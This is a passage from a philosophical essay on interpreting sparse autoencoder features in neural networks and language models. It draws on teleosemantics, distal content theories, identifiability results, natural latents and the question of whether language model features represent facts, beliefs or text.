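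The unit may still be a real feature. A language model may have far more features than an SAE has units, so each SAE could find a different selection of real ones. Paulo and Belrose are more sceptical and recommend treating an SAE's units as one useful way of dividing up the activation space. We can't tell which view is right from the similarity figures alone.

Changing the dictionary size causes a similar problem. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved units from larger SAEs into smaller ones in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Some units improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions because they carried information it had missed. Others made the reconstructions worse because the smaller SAE already had units for the same information, and the new units could help only by replacing those.

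Some units in the larger SAEs seemed to be combinations of simpler features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE could have six units, one for each colour and shape. An SAE with nine units could have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and would then need only one active unit per picture instead of two. Leask and colleagues found a unit for "Einstein" that they could break down into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

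Whether a response counts as off-label can depend on the SAE's dictionary. A blue circle is off-label for a "blue square" unit in one SAE but not for a "blue" unit in another, even though the network's activations are the same. If the "blue square" unit responds weakly to blue circles, that may show only that the network stores colour separately from shape.

### Directions that have no label

All four explanations assume there is a correct label, even if nobody has found it. Some interpretability researchers doubt that every direction has one. They accept that networks store a lot of information in directions, which many experiments support, but they doubt that each direction stands for something a person could recognise on its own.

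A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps count of the repetitions. The program uses this count, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so someone who compared it with the inputs might find no pattern. If a direction in a network had a similar role, its activity would look off-label under any label based on the texts that activate it. We could understand the direction only by understanding the computation it belonged to.

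A direction might also have a single content that the researcher doesn't recognise. Suppose a network monitors a physical system and one direction tracks the system's entropy. The direction's activity rises when the system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix at a constant temperature. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might label the direction "heat" and then count its response to the mixing gases as an error or a second meaning. This is a case of wider content, but "wider" is misleading because the content is one quantity, not a list of separate things.

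A feature also may not mean the same thing everywhere. In small language models, later layers seem to use some SAE features to determine whether a noun is singular or plural, yet the texts that activate these features most strongly suggest a more specific label. The general label may be right for one computation and the specific label for another.

A network's output may also depend on something that no direction represents. A chess program can choose a move because it scored best in a search through thousands of positions, although no part of the program represents that reason. Researchers who found no feature representing the reason would be wrong to conclude that the program chose at random.

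I think these examples count against assuming that every feature has a short label, but they don't show that labels are generally useless. The "violin" feature may have a good label even if its neighbour has none. The examples do give researchers a reason to leave some features unlabelled instead of adding alternatives to a label until it fits all the activating texts.

### Wrong in the same way every time

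Errors can be regular, so a "coffee" feature that is active on every coffin doesn't necessarily represent coffins. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, a circle always looks smaller when surrounded by large circles than when surrounded by small ones. Artiga uses this illusion to show that teleosemantics allows for regular errors. We have a system for judging sizes because it usually judges them correctly, and the illusion is a by-product. The "coffee" feature could be wrong about every coffin for the same kind of reason.

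Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, discusses a more extreme kind of error. A representation reliably misrepresents a property if it ascribes the property falsely every time, and regularly does so in the same kinds of circumstances. For example, if nothing in the world were really coloured, our experiences of red would always be false, even though ripe tomatoes would still reliably cause them.

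Her other example is weight. An object that is hard to lift feels heavy in itself, but how hard it is to lift also depends on its surroundings, such as the planet it is on. If our sense of heaviness represents a property that objects have in themselves, it may always be wrong, yet it still helps us tell objects apart. Representing heaviness this way would explain why people expect a rock that is hard to lift on Earth to be hard to lift on the moon.

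Mendelovici argues that theories based on tracking or selection can't allow for "clean" cases, in which a representation is always wrong yet useful, stable over generations and firmly connected to its cause. If a state regularly occurs with some condition and thereby helps the animals that have it, selection will preserve it for that reason. A teleosemantic theory then implies that the state correctly represents that condition. On such a theory, a representation could be always wrong for a while after the environment changed, but not permanently.

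According to Mendelovici, Artiga agrees that teleosemantics rules out clean cases but doesn't see this as a problem. He argues that if a property explains why we have a representation, the property must have existed. Mendelovici replies that we could then prove that colours exist by noticing that we have useful experiences of them, without investigating the objects. She compares this to a theory on which we imagine only what is true. The theory would let its defenders "predict" the future from their imagination, but that is no reason to accept the theory.

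The dispute affects what kinds of error we can attribute to a feature. Suppose a network's training pictures contain mules but no horses, and the developers call the mules horses. On a teleosemantic theory, a feature that lowers the loss by responding to the mules represents mules, whatever the developers call them. Mendelovici's argument allows that the feature represents horses and is always wrong, but something other than tracking and selection would then have to give it that content.

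Networks can also keep making errors that would not last in animals, because natural selection continues after an environment changes and training usually doesn't. If someone moved the denoising network to a dairy farm with no horses, its horse feature could fire on cows for years. Its training would still give the feature the content "horse", so all of those activations would be false. Even if a feature had responded only to cows since the network was moved, that wouldn't show that it represents cows.

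### Telling the explanations apart

A list of activating texts fits all four explanations, so researchers have to change the inputs, the network's activations or the SAE to tell them apart. Three tests of why the "coffee" feature fires on coffins would typically give the following results.

| Test | Network mistaken | Leak | Wider content | Bad SAE direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the overlapping features | Activity remains | Activity disappears | Activity remains | Unclear |
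| Train a different SAE | Activity remains | Activity may remain | Activity remains | Activity often disappears |
| Switch the feature off on texts about coffins | Predictions improve | Predictions improve or don't change | Predictions get worse | Unclear |

The violin feature shows how subtraction works. If its activity on a text about skiing is pure interference, the reading is 0.62, and subtracting the contributions of the snow and ski directions leaves zero. If the network had also activated the violin direction at strength 1, the reading would be 1.62, and subtraction would leave 1. But the researcher needs to know the directions of the overlapping features and how strongly each is present. If this information comes from an SAE, its mistakes affect the result. Subtraction also can't show whether a remainder of 1 is due to a mistake by the network or to wider content.

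A simpler method is to change the inputs, using texts about snow without skis and skis without snow. Neither activates the violin feature, so it doesn't represent snow or skis separately. But a feature that represented skiing in snow might also fail to activate on either. The method can also count against a correct label. In Prieto and colleagues' network, the word "Beatles" on its own produces a very poor reading of "Beatles", although the network recognises the word well in ordinary passages.

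How strongly a feature responds can be another clue. In the pentagon, a leak gives a reading of 0.62, while a violin alone gives 1. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, found that one SAE unit sometimes responds to several topics at clearly different strengths. They measured how well strength separates the topics, on a scale from 0 to 1. For four kinds of news article, the average was 0.34 for the network's own neurons and 0.65 for SAE units. But a weak response isn't always a leak. It could also come from a less typical example of what the feature represents, or be a sign that the network is less certain.

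Training a different SAE on the same network is the most direct way to check whether the first SAE is at fault. If the off-label activity disappears, the first SAE probably caused it. If the activity remains, both SAEs may contain the same error, because the correlations that lead one narrow SAE to mix two features will affect another in the same way. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. It can then score each SAE unit on how often it is active without its best-matching feature and how often it is inactive when that feature is present. These scores show which kinds of SAE make fewer errors, but not whether a particular unit in a language model is one of those errors.

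One might also compare separately trained networks. If a leak is an accident of how one network arranged its features, another network should have different leaks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares the angles between the directions for the same classes across ten small networks for each kind of data. The angles in different networks had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, but 0.80 to 0.92 when the inputs were all correlated with each other. So on correlated data, the same leak may recur across networks without being part of the feature's content.

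Switching the feature off provides evidence about how the model uses it. If the model then predicts the rest of a sentence about a funeral more accurately, the activity was hurting prediction, which suggests a mistake or a leak. If it predicts less accurately, the activity was useful, perhaps because later layers use the feature to spell words that begin with "coff". But the "short" unit had a large effect on spelling only because it had absorbed part of another feature, so a useful effect may not come from what the unit's label describes. A leak can also be useful, as it is for "Beatles".

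Suppose the "coffee" feature passes every check, so its activity on coffins remains after subtraction, appears in several SAEs, and makes the model's predictions worse. These results are good evidence of an error if content depends on training or use. But someone who thinks a feature represents whatever it tracks best can accept them all and still label the feature "words that begin with 'coff'".

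## How far up the causal chain: picking out a distal cause

The invented horse feature responds to horses only through one kind of outline, so the outline is always the cause it tracks best. Theories based on training or later layers can still label the feature "horse". A theory based on what activates the feature needs another way to pick out horses rather than the outline, and most proposals rely on features that several different patterns can activate.

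### Converging routes

Dretske made the original proposal in 1986, and Garson explains and defends it in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*. Dretske conceded that nothing favours the distal cause over the proximal one in a creature with only one way of detecting something, such as a bacterium that detects north with a tiny internal magnet. But suppose an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and each is enough to produce the same internal state. The state can't be about the image on the retina or about the sound, because either can produce it without the other, and the two routes have only the snake in common.

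We can check this with a variation on the horse example. Suppose a network processes 10,000 video clips with sound, and one feature is active whenever a clip contains a horse-like outline or a neigh. There is a horse in 1,000 of the clips. It is visible but silent in 500, audible but out of view in 400, and both visible and audible in 100. Another 50 clips show a bush with a horse-like outline, and another 50 contain someone imitating a neigh.

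| Candidate | Clips | Backward probability | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse-like outline | 650 | 59% | 0.24 |
| Neigh | 550 | 50% | 0.20 |
| Horse | 1,000 | 91% | 0.42 |
| Outline or neigh | 1,100 | 100% | 0.50 |

The forward probability is 1 for all four. The horse now scores higher than the outline on the other two measures, because the outline no longer screens it off. If a clip contains no outline, learning that there is a horse still makes the feature more likely to be active, because the horse might be audible.

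The bottom row raises an obvious objection, because "outline or neigh" is also a proximal cause and matches the feature perfectly. Dretske's answer was that some animals keep learning new signs. In Garson's example, a kangaroo rat that can already see and hear rattlesnakes learns to recognise their smell. Its "snake" state now has three triggers instead of two, and it may acquire a fourth. We could list the triggers at any moment, but the list keeps changing. If the state has one content throughout, that content must be the snake.

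This seems to give the state two contents, a permanent one (the snake) and a temporary one (the current list), and Dretske wrote as though it did. Garson thinks this was a mistake. On a teleosemantic theory, a state's content depends on its function. The rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever signs the rat learns to use, and no mechanism found throughout the species has the function of responding to a particular list, so the list isn't part of the content.

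Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that the appeal to learning and unchanging meaning doesn't establish that misrepresentation is possible. One could also use Garson's own wording to object to the argument. "Whatever sign learning has recruited" is a single description that stays the same as the list of signs grows, and it describes something proximal. To exclude it, we have to say that learning recruits these signs because they come from snakes, which is a claim about why the mechanism exists.

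The weights of most networks stay fixed after training, so their features acquire no new triggers. During training, though, gradient descent can add triggers, much as the rat does when it learns. If responding to neighs as well as outlines lowers the loss, gradient descent will strengthen the connection from neighs to the feature. If the loss falls because neighs come from horses, then the horse explains why both routes lead to the same feature. The argument works in this case but depends on the feature's history as well as its current triggers.

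### Constancy mechanisms

Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, offers a solution that doesn't require learning. He builds on Neander's theory but excludes the pattern of light on the retina in a different way, by appealing to perceptual constancy, the ability to respond in the same way to the same object under different viewing conditions.

Size constancy is the simplest case. An object's height is

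height = 2 × distance × tan(visual angle ÷ 2).

In Schulte's example, the brain cells a toad uses to detect worms respond to an object 1 cm high both from about 29 cm away, where it fills 2 degrees of the toad's visual field, and from about 1.7 cm, where it fills 32 degrees. No particular retinal pattern is present every time the cells respond. Schulte concludes that they represent the small, elongated, moving object, because it is the only external condition that is always present.

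Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, describe how a constancy mechanism can work without reasoning. A square table produces a different image from each side of the room, and a table of another shape could produce any one of these images. The visual system selects one shape by relying on regularities that hold in normal surroundings. For example, tables rarely change shape as we walk around them, so the system in effect ignores that possibility.

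Schulte adds two conditions. The content must be the most natural of the normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive, which rules out saying that the toad's cells represent a long disjunction of retinal patterns. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate of them, which stops it from going too far up the causal chain. Suppose an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads evolved to catch red insects because they need potassium. "Red speck" and "potassium-rich snack" are equally natural, so Schulte chooses the red speck, the more immediate cause.

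Garson raises three objections:

- Constancy mechanisms are one way of connecting many inputs to one state, and as far as Garson can tell they work within a single sense. Dretske's argument also covers a state that both sight and sound can produce. Schulte supports his narrower condition with the same argument, so he gives no reason for the restriction.
- The naturalness condition gives the right answer, but nothing else in the theory explains why contents should be natural. Dretske needs no extra condition, because he only points out that some animals do in fact learn new signs.
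- The red insects don't raise a distality problem at all. We already agree that the toad's state is about the insect, and the question is which of the insect's properties it represents.

Garson grants that Schulte might defend the restriction by saying he only wanted to explain perception. But Garson argues that a more general theory is better if it works equally well, and he recommends combining Dretske's solution with Neander's theory. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Garson's criticisms fail and defends his own proposal against Garson's alternative.

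Adams and Maher raise a more basic doubt about the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that a sensory state represents something if and only if it comes from a constancy mechanism. Drawing on the work of John Haugeland, they argue that a constancy mechanism isn't different enough from a simple sensory response. If the simple response doesn't represent anything, adding a correction for viewing conditions doesn't change that. Many networks correct for size or lighting to some extent. If Adams and Maher are right, this alone doesn't show that the networks' features have content.

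### What colour constancy leaves in the input

A more damaging objection to Schulte is that a constancy mechanism can use only its input, so when its response stays the same, something in the input may have stayed the same too. Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* shows this with a simple model of colour vision.

Two surfaces fill an animal's view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, while surface B is grey and reflects half. The light reaching the eye from each surface equals the illumination on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Suppose the animal's visual system treats whatever sends the most light to the eye as white, a rule that early researchers on colour constancy proposed.

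| Conditions | Light falling on A | Light falling on B | Light from A | Light from B | Looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, even light | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim, even light | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven light | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

The rule works in even light but produces an illusion in uneven light. When the light is even, surface A looks white whether the light is bright or dim, although it sends half as much light to the eye when the light is dim. Schulte would say that no amount of light is common to these two correct cases, so the animal's "white" state must represent the white surface. But in both cases A sends more light than B. This relation is a property of the light reaching the eye, and it is present whenever the state is, including during the illusion. So there is as good a case that the visual system's function is to respond to this relation as that its function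 is to respond to white surfaces.

Real colour vision is much more complicated, but Balthazar argues that leading models of it use the same strategy. They calculate a more complex property of the light and use it as a stand-in for the colour of the surface.

Schulte could reply that being white is a more natural property than sending more light than one's neighbour, because the latter is a relation. Balthazar answers that some relations, such as distance, are as natural as any property. The physical basis of colour is also relational. An electron absorbs a photon only if the photon's energy equals the gap between the electron's current energy level and a vacant higher one, and these gaps help determine which light a surface reflects. Schulte might then choose the surface's general disposition to reflect certain wavelengths. But very different physical arrangements can give a surface that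 disposition, so it looks like a disjunction of those arrangements.

Balthazar also points out that a constancy mechanism helps Schulte only if viewing conditions varied while selection was shaping the system. If every ancestor saw worms at the same distance, the same retinal pattern was present every time, and the toad's ability to cope with other distances played no part in its evolution. Likewise, if developers train a network only on horses photographed from the side at ten metres, its features may handle other distances, but on Schulte's theory this can't make them represent horses.

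The philosophers in this dispute mostly agree that connecting many inputs to one state is a step towards distal content, but they disagree about what stops the content from being the property that all those inputs share. In an artificial network, the inputs that activate a feature always share such a property, because the feature's activity is a mathematical function of the numbers in the input. The property of making this function high fits the feature perfectly, whether or not we have a shorter description of it. Connecting many inputs to one state can make this property very complicated, but ruling it out as the content requires either a preference for simple causes or an appeal to why the feature exists and what the network uses it for.

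### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One of the best-known features in a language model responds to far more varied inputs than an outline and a neigh. Templeton and colleagues found it in the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with about 34 million units. Nearly all the texts that most strongly activate it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers also gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. In every case, the feature had the highest average activity of any in the SAE. It was also active on images of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

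These inputs have no spelling or arrangement of pixels in common. The Russian name translates the words "golden gate", and the Greek name spells their English pronunciation in Greek letters. On Dretske's argument, the feature can't represent any of these names or a pattern in the photographs, because the other inputs activate it just as well.

Other features in the same model give cleaner examples, because the researchers could change one thing at a time. One feature was active on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program, and on similar bugs in C and Scheme programs. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English directions, and it was also active on a division by zero, where nothing was misspelt, which suggests that it didn't represent that kind of misspelling. When the researchers set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted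 the output the program would have had without the bug.

Another feature was active on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as a function that adds two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplied them. When "bar" just called a second function, the feature was active only if that function added. The word was the same each time, so it can't be what the feature represents. When the researchers turned the feature up on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model gave the answer as 3. Adding is a property of the program, though, so the feature represents something beyond individual words but still in the text.

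The bridge feature could also represent a topic in its inputs rather than the bridge itself, since its triggers share a topic as well as a bridge. Across languages, Wikipedia's opening sentences on the bridge also tend to mention San Francisco, a strait and a suspension bridge. The feature responds more weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere, which fits a loose topic fairly well. Templeton and colleagues also consider several of the last section's explanations for off-label activity, including interference and an imperfect SAE.

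They found it hard to measure how reliably the feature responds to all texts about the bridge, because nobody has an unbiased way to produce such texts. When they steered the model by setting the feature to ten times its highest normal value, the model claimed to be the Golden Gate Bridge. This links the feature to the bridge more than to San Francisco in general, but a feature for the topic of the bridge could have the same effect.

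Following Garson's point about the red insects, we can ask separately which object the feature concerns and which property it attributes to that object. The object could be the bridge, and the property could be that the present text or image is about it. The content would then be "this input is about the Golden Gate Bridge", which is a claim about both the bridge and the input's topic. It would be true of a novel in which the bridge collapses and false of a guide to Alcatraz, so the feature's weak activity on the guide would be an error. If the content were instead that the bridge is nearby, almost all the feature's activity on text would be an error.

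Convergence inside a network also raises a difficulty that is less obvious with Dretske's animals. The routes from Chinese, Greek and photographs have to meet somewhere. If they meet in an early-layer feature and a middle-layer feature only copies the result, everything that activates the later feature activates the earlier one first. The two features respond to equally varied inputs, but the later one has a single proximal cause inside the network. To label both "Golden Gate Bridge", we have to exclude earlier activations as candidates, as Eliasmith's rule did, or appeal to what the network uses the features for.

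Researchers have since applied SAEs to other models that process images. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, mention work on CLIP, which matches images with captions, and DINOv2, which processes only images. They also give a mathematical argument for expecting networks to recover the hidden causes of their data.

### Recovering the hidden causes of data

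Suppose that hidden variables **z** produce the data **x** through some complicated process *g*. One variable might say whether the scene contains an elephant, another whether it contains a pink ball. A network then turns the data into activations **y** through another complicated process *f*:

**y** = *f*(**x**) = *f*(*g*(**z**)).

The researcher sees **x** and **y** but not **z**. Identifiability theory is about when **y** determines **z**, and how much ambiguity remains. Klindt and colleagues build on a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks that learn to classify. The theorem assumes, among other things about how the data arise, that the hidden variables cluster by class. If these assumptions hold and training reaches the best possible loss, the combined process from **z** to **y** is linear, however complicated *f* and *g* are separately. The network therefore recovers the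 hidden variables "up to a linear transformation".

A small example shows what this leaves open. Suppose the hidden variables are a horse, of strength *h*, and a rider, of strength *r*, and the network has two neurons with activations

*y*₁ = *h* + *r* and *y*₂ = *h* − *r*.

Each neuron mixes the two causes, but (*y*₁ + *y*₂) ÷ 2 is exactly *h*, so there is a direction for the horse. The theorem would also hold for many other mixtures, so it doesn't determine which direction that is.

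To find the direction, Klindt and colleagues turn to sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. It relies on most hidden causes being absent most of the time. If there are *N* possible causes and at most *K* are present at once, then a layer can keep enough information to recover them if its number of dimensions *M* exceeds roughly

*K* log(*N* ÷ *K*),

multiplied by a constant. With a million possible causes and 100 present at once, this is about 920 (using natural logarithms). Ideal sparse coding would then recover them up to permutation and scaling. We would get the right list of causes, but in an unknown order and in unknown units, so a researcher would still have to work out which one was the horse.

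Klindt and colleagues also report a simple test of linearity. They gave a vision network three pictures, one of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The activations for the first two pictures added up to approximately those for the third. The same was true of photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. Over ten examples, the effect was statistically significant in the network's activations but not in the pixels. We'd expect this if the network had undone some of the complexity of how pictures arise, though ten examples are too few to establish how far it holds.

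Several of the assumptions fail for real networks and data:

- The theorem assumes that training finds the best possible solution, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.
- It assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables. Under superposition a layer has fewer, so the theorem and the sparse-coding step don't fit together exactly.
- Some variables, such as the direction an object faces, form a circle or a more complicated shape, and a straight line in activation space can't capture them fully.
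- SAEs don't recover the causes as well as ideal sparse coding would, because their encoders are too simple. Klindt and colleagues suggest that this may explain why SAEs trained on the same network find different features.
- Adding up directions loses track of what belongs to what. The sum for a blue triangle and a red square is the same as for a red triangle and a blue square.

The most important assumption for our question is that *g* is invertible, so that the data determine the hidden variables. A picture of an empty-looking field with a horse behind the hedge violates this, as does a picture of a perfect replica of a horse, because no network could determine from either picture whether a horse is there. Assuming invertibility therefore excludes the cases in which there is a horse but no horse-like outline, or a horse-like outline but no horse.

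Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that positing a set of true causes behind the data is controversial. They offer another reading, on which **z** consists of features we extract from the data, whether or not those features generated it. The mathematics works on either reading, so a proof that a network has recovered **z** doesn't show whether **z** contains animals or only patterns that pictures of animals have in common.

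### Natural latents

Wentworth, who gave the example of the cow at night, has worked on a way to single out some hidden variables without assuming a true list of causes. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when one agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever latent the other uses. The two agents could be a person and a network.

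Their answer is that the latent Λ must meet two conditions on the observations *X*₁ and *X*₂:

- **Mediation:** the observations are independent of each other given Λ, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to determine Λ, so the remaining uncertainty H(Λ | *X*₁) and H(Λ | *X*₂) is zero.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can measure it from any large enough part of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one part give no further information about a distant part.

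The conditions also exclude some proximal causes. Suppose two photographs show the same animal, which is equally likely to be a horse or a cow. In each photograph the animal faces left or right at random, so there are four possible outlines. For each candidate, the table shows how much information the photographs still share once we know the candidate, and how uncertain we remain about the candidate if we see only the less informative photograph.

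| Candidate | Information still shared (bits) | Uncertainty after one photograph (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the animal is a horse or a cow | 0 | 0 |
| The exact outline in the first photograph | 0 | 1 |
| The exact outlines in both photographs | 0 | 1 |
| That there is an animal | 1 | 0 |

Only the kind of animal meets both conditions. The exact outline in the first photograph fails redundancy, because we can't work out from the second photograph which way the animal was facing in the first. The mere presence of an animal fails mediation, because even if we knew an animal was present, we could still use one photograph to predict which animal is in the other.

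The main proof starts with a network that uses some other latent that meets the mediation condition. Everything the two photographs have in common has to pass through that latent. This includes the kind of animal, which can be read from either photograph, so the network's latent must determine it. The redundancy condition is also necessary. The network could use either whole photograph as its latent, since each meets the mediation condition trivially. A person's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of the network's only if each photograph determines it.

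This gives some reason to expect a network to contain the information "horse" even if it learned very differently from us. It doesn't follow that the network has a feature for horses. A network that used the exact outline in the first photograph would contain the information, but it might have one direction for horses facing left and another for horses facing right.

The theorem also doesn't completely exclude the outline. In the example, "some horse-like outline or other" is true exactly when the animal is a horse, so it is mathematically the same variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that any two natural latents for the same observations determine each other. This is the same objection that Dretske answered by appealing to learning and Schulte by appealing to naturalness. If some of the photographs showed statues of horses, "horse-shaped" would still meet both conditions, but "horse" would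 fail redundancy, because we couldn't tell from any photograph whether the animal was real.

Exact natural latents are rare, so the theorems allow approximate ones, with errors measured in bits. These errors can be large. In the 10,000 scenes from the first section, our uncertainty about whether there is a horse is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether there is a horse-like outline still leaves 0.16 bits, a third of the original uncertainty.

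According to the comments on *Natural Latents The Math*, an earlier post on the idea, real data would also need certain combinations of observations to almost never occur. For example, if one part of a gas indicates 10°C, another part must have almost no chance of indicating 20°C. If every combination of observations has a substantial probability, the only exact natural latent is a trivial one. A weaker version of redundancy requires only that we can still recover the latent after dropping any one observation from a large sample. This version suits averages, such as the mean of a large group, but *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses the stronger version, in which any single observation is enough to recover the latent.

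Whether a natural latent exists may also depend on how someone divides the data into variables. One commenter imagined taking a doughnut from each of three boxes. All the boxes have the same ratio of big to small doughnuts, but only two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The extra link between those two boxes seems to prevent a natural latent for all three. Another commenter suggested treating size and flavour as separate variables, which could give the three boxes a latent for size. But the same commenter admitted that someone searching for convenient divisions might find "abstractions" in unrelated things.

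For physical observations, one reply proposed dividing the data by place and time, since every sensor has a particular location. How to divide a language model's training text is less clear. If each observation is a document about the same horse, the documents may share facts about the horse, but also a language, a genre and errors that one writer copied from another. All of these help explain why the documents resemble each other, so a latent that makes them independent would have to include much more than the horse.

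## Text, writers or the world: the case of language models

Documents about the same horse can share a mistake, because the horse affects each document only through a writer. If a language model learns only from text, everything the text describes also reaches the model through writers, so the causal chain behind its features has extra links. For example, Paris is in France, people learn this, and some of them write it down. A program then splits their sentences into tokens, and the tokens activate a feature.

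Suppose a feature is active when a model processes the words "Paris is in" and makes "France" more likely to come next, and researchers label it "Paris is in France". The feature might represent the fact, what people believe, what people write, or just which words go together. In ordinary text all four nearly always coincide, so only unusual cases distinguish them.

| Which does the feature represent? | A case that separates them |
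|---|---|
| The fact, or what people believe | A widely believed falsehood, or a change of borders that nobody has heard about yet |
| What people believe, or what they write | A novel in which Paris belongs to Italy, or a truth too obvious for anyone to write down |
| What people write, or which words go together | "Nobody I met in Paris, Texas, had been to France", which has both words but doesn't make the claim |

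Only the last candidate is purely about words. A feature that represents what people write about Paris is still partly about Paris, much as a report of a rumour is partly about the person concerned. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, suggests that different concepts may refer to the world in different ways. A model might represent colours because its internal states are arranged as colours are, and a person or a city because the model belongs to the chain of speakers who pass on the name. A feature could then be about Paris because the writers of the training text used the name for that city. This would not settle whether the feature represents where Paris is or where people say it is.

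### Contact through other people

Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn what words mean. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, retells their thought experiment. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus listens in. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, then breaks the connection and starts answering one of the speakers itself. Its answers may be convincing, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the word "coconut" to them.

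Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's vectors (lists of numbers) can be about anything outside text without a human interpreter. They think a vector can, but only if it carries information about the thing it represents and was selected for carrying that information.

They consider the information condition the easy one to meet. People write about coconuts partly because they have come across them, so text carries information about coconuts, and so does a network trained on it. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts about it are still about uranium. Williams sees a significant hurdle here, because people also write about things that are absent, past or imaginary. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby, although a large collection of texts may be excellent evidence of what coconuts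 are like.

Carrying information isn't enough to determine which of the four candidates a feature represents. On most probabilistic theories the feature would represent tokens, because the tokens screen off their own causes, as the outline screened off the horse.

### Matching structures

A feature might instead get its content from its place in a larger pattern. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers structural theories of this kind along with informational ones, and finds strong evidence that language models meet the conditions of leading theories. Williams examines more closely what the structural evidence must include.

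One of his examples is a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who gave three language models the names of colours and compared the models' activations with a standard map of how colours look. Names of similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. In another study, Gurnee and Tegmark found that activity along certain dimensions followed the order of historical events.

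A match of this kind is not enough for representation. Distances between points in a frog's neural activity might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would explain nothing about the frog. The match in the colour study could also come from word use alone. People use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so the statistics of colour words reflect the similarities between colours, and a model that had learned only those statistics would reflect them too.

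Williams therefore asks whether the system exploits the match, which requires that later processing depends on the relations between its states. He cites experiments by Merullo and colleagues on questions about capital cities. At certain layers, a model added a particular vector to its activations and went on to answer "Warsaw" when it would otherwise have answered "Poland". Adding the same vector in other cases pushed "China" towards "Beijing" and "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. Williams speculates that a model might find the vector by comparing a known pair:

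**h**(Warsaw) ≈ **h**(Poland) + [**h**(Paris) − **h**(France)],

where **h** is the list of activations for each name. If so, the relation between a country and its capital would have a counterpart that the model really uses.

The model's success must also depend on how well its states match what they are supposed to represent. Whether it does depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, hardly anyone hears of it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write next, because most people still write "Warsaw". Williams decides which task the model has by looking at what its training rewarded.

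### What predicting text rewards

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose that 100 of the texts contain the words "The capital of Australia is". In this invented example, 70 continue with "Sydney", which is wrong, and 30 with "Canberra", which is right. If nothing else in the texts helps the model to predict which word comes next, its average loss in bits is

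−0.7 log₂ P(Sydney) − 0.3 log₂ P(Canberra).

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when the model copies the frequencies and gives Sydney a probability of 0.7. If it gives Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1, the loss is 1.10 bits. If it gives Canberra, the right answer, 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, the loss is more than twice as high, at 2.37 bits.

Williams holds that pre-training favours likely continuations, whether or not they are true. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) also expresses doubt that a task about the probabilities of words involves a function directed at the world.

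The frequencies that matter are those in the text developers keep. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant describes how developers remove duplicates, texts with blacklisted words and texts too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. He concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts that its makers have constructed, and doesn't represent the world directly. His claim concerns the whole model, which he treats like a scientific model or a city map. The model's features could still have contents of their own, as the symbols on a map do.

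Keeping track of facts can also help a model predict text. Suppose that careful writers give "Canberra" as Australia's capital, careless writers give "Sydney", and the earlier sentences show which kind of writer produced the text. A model that can produce both answers could then reduce its loss on that word almost to zero. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) argues more generally that tracking truth is useful in so many contexts that models may well represent whether some sentences are true. In the Canberra example, though, a feature for what careful writers say would predict the word equally well.

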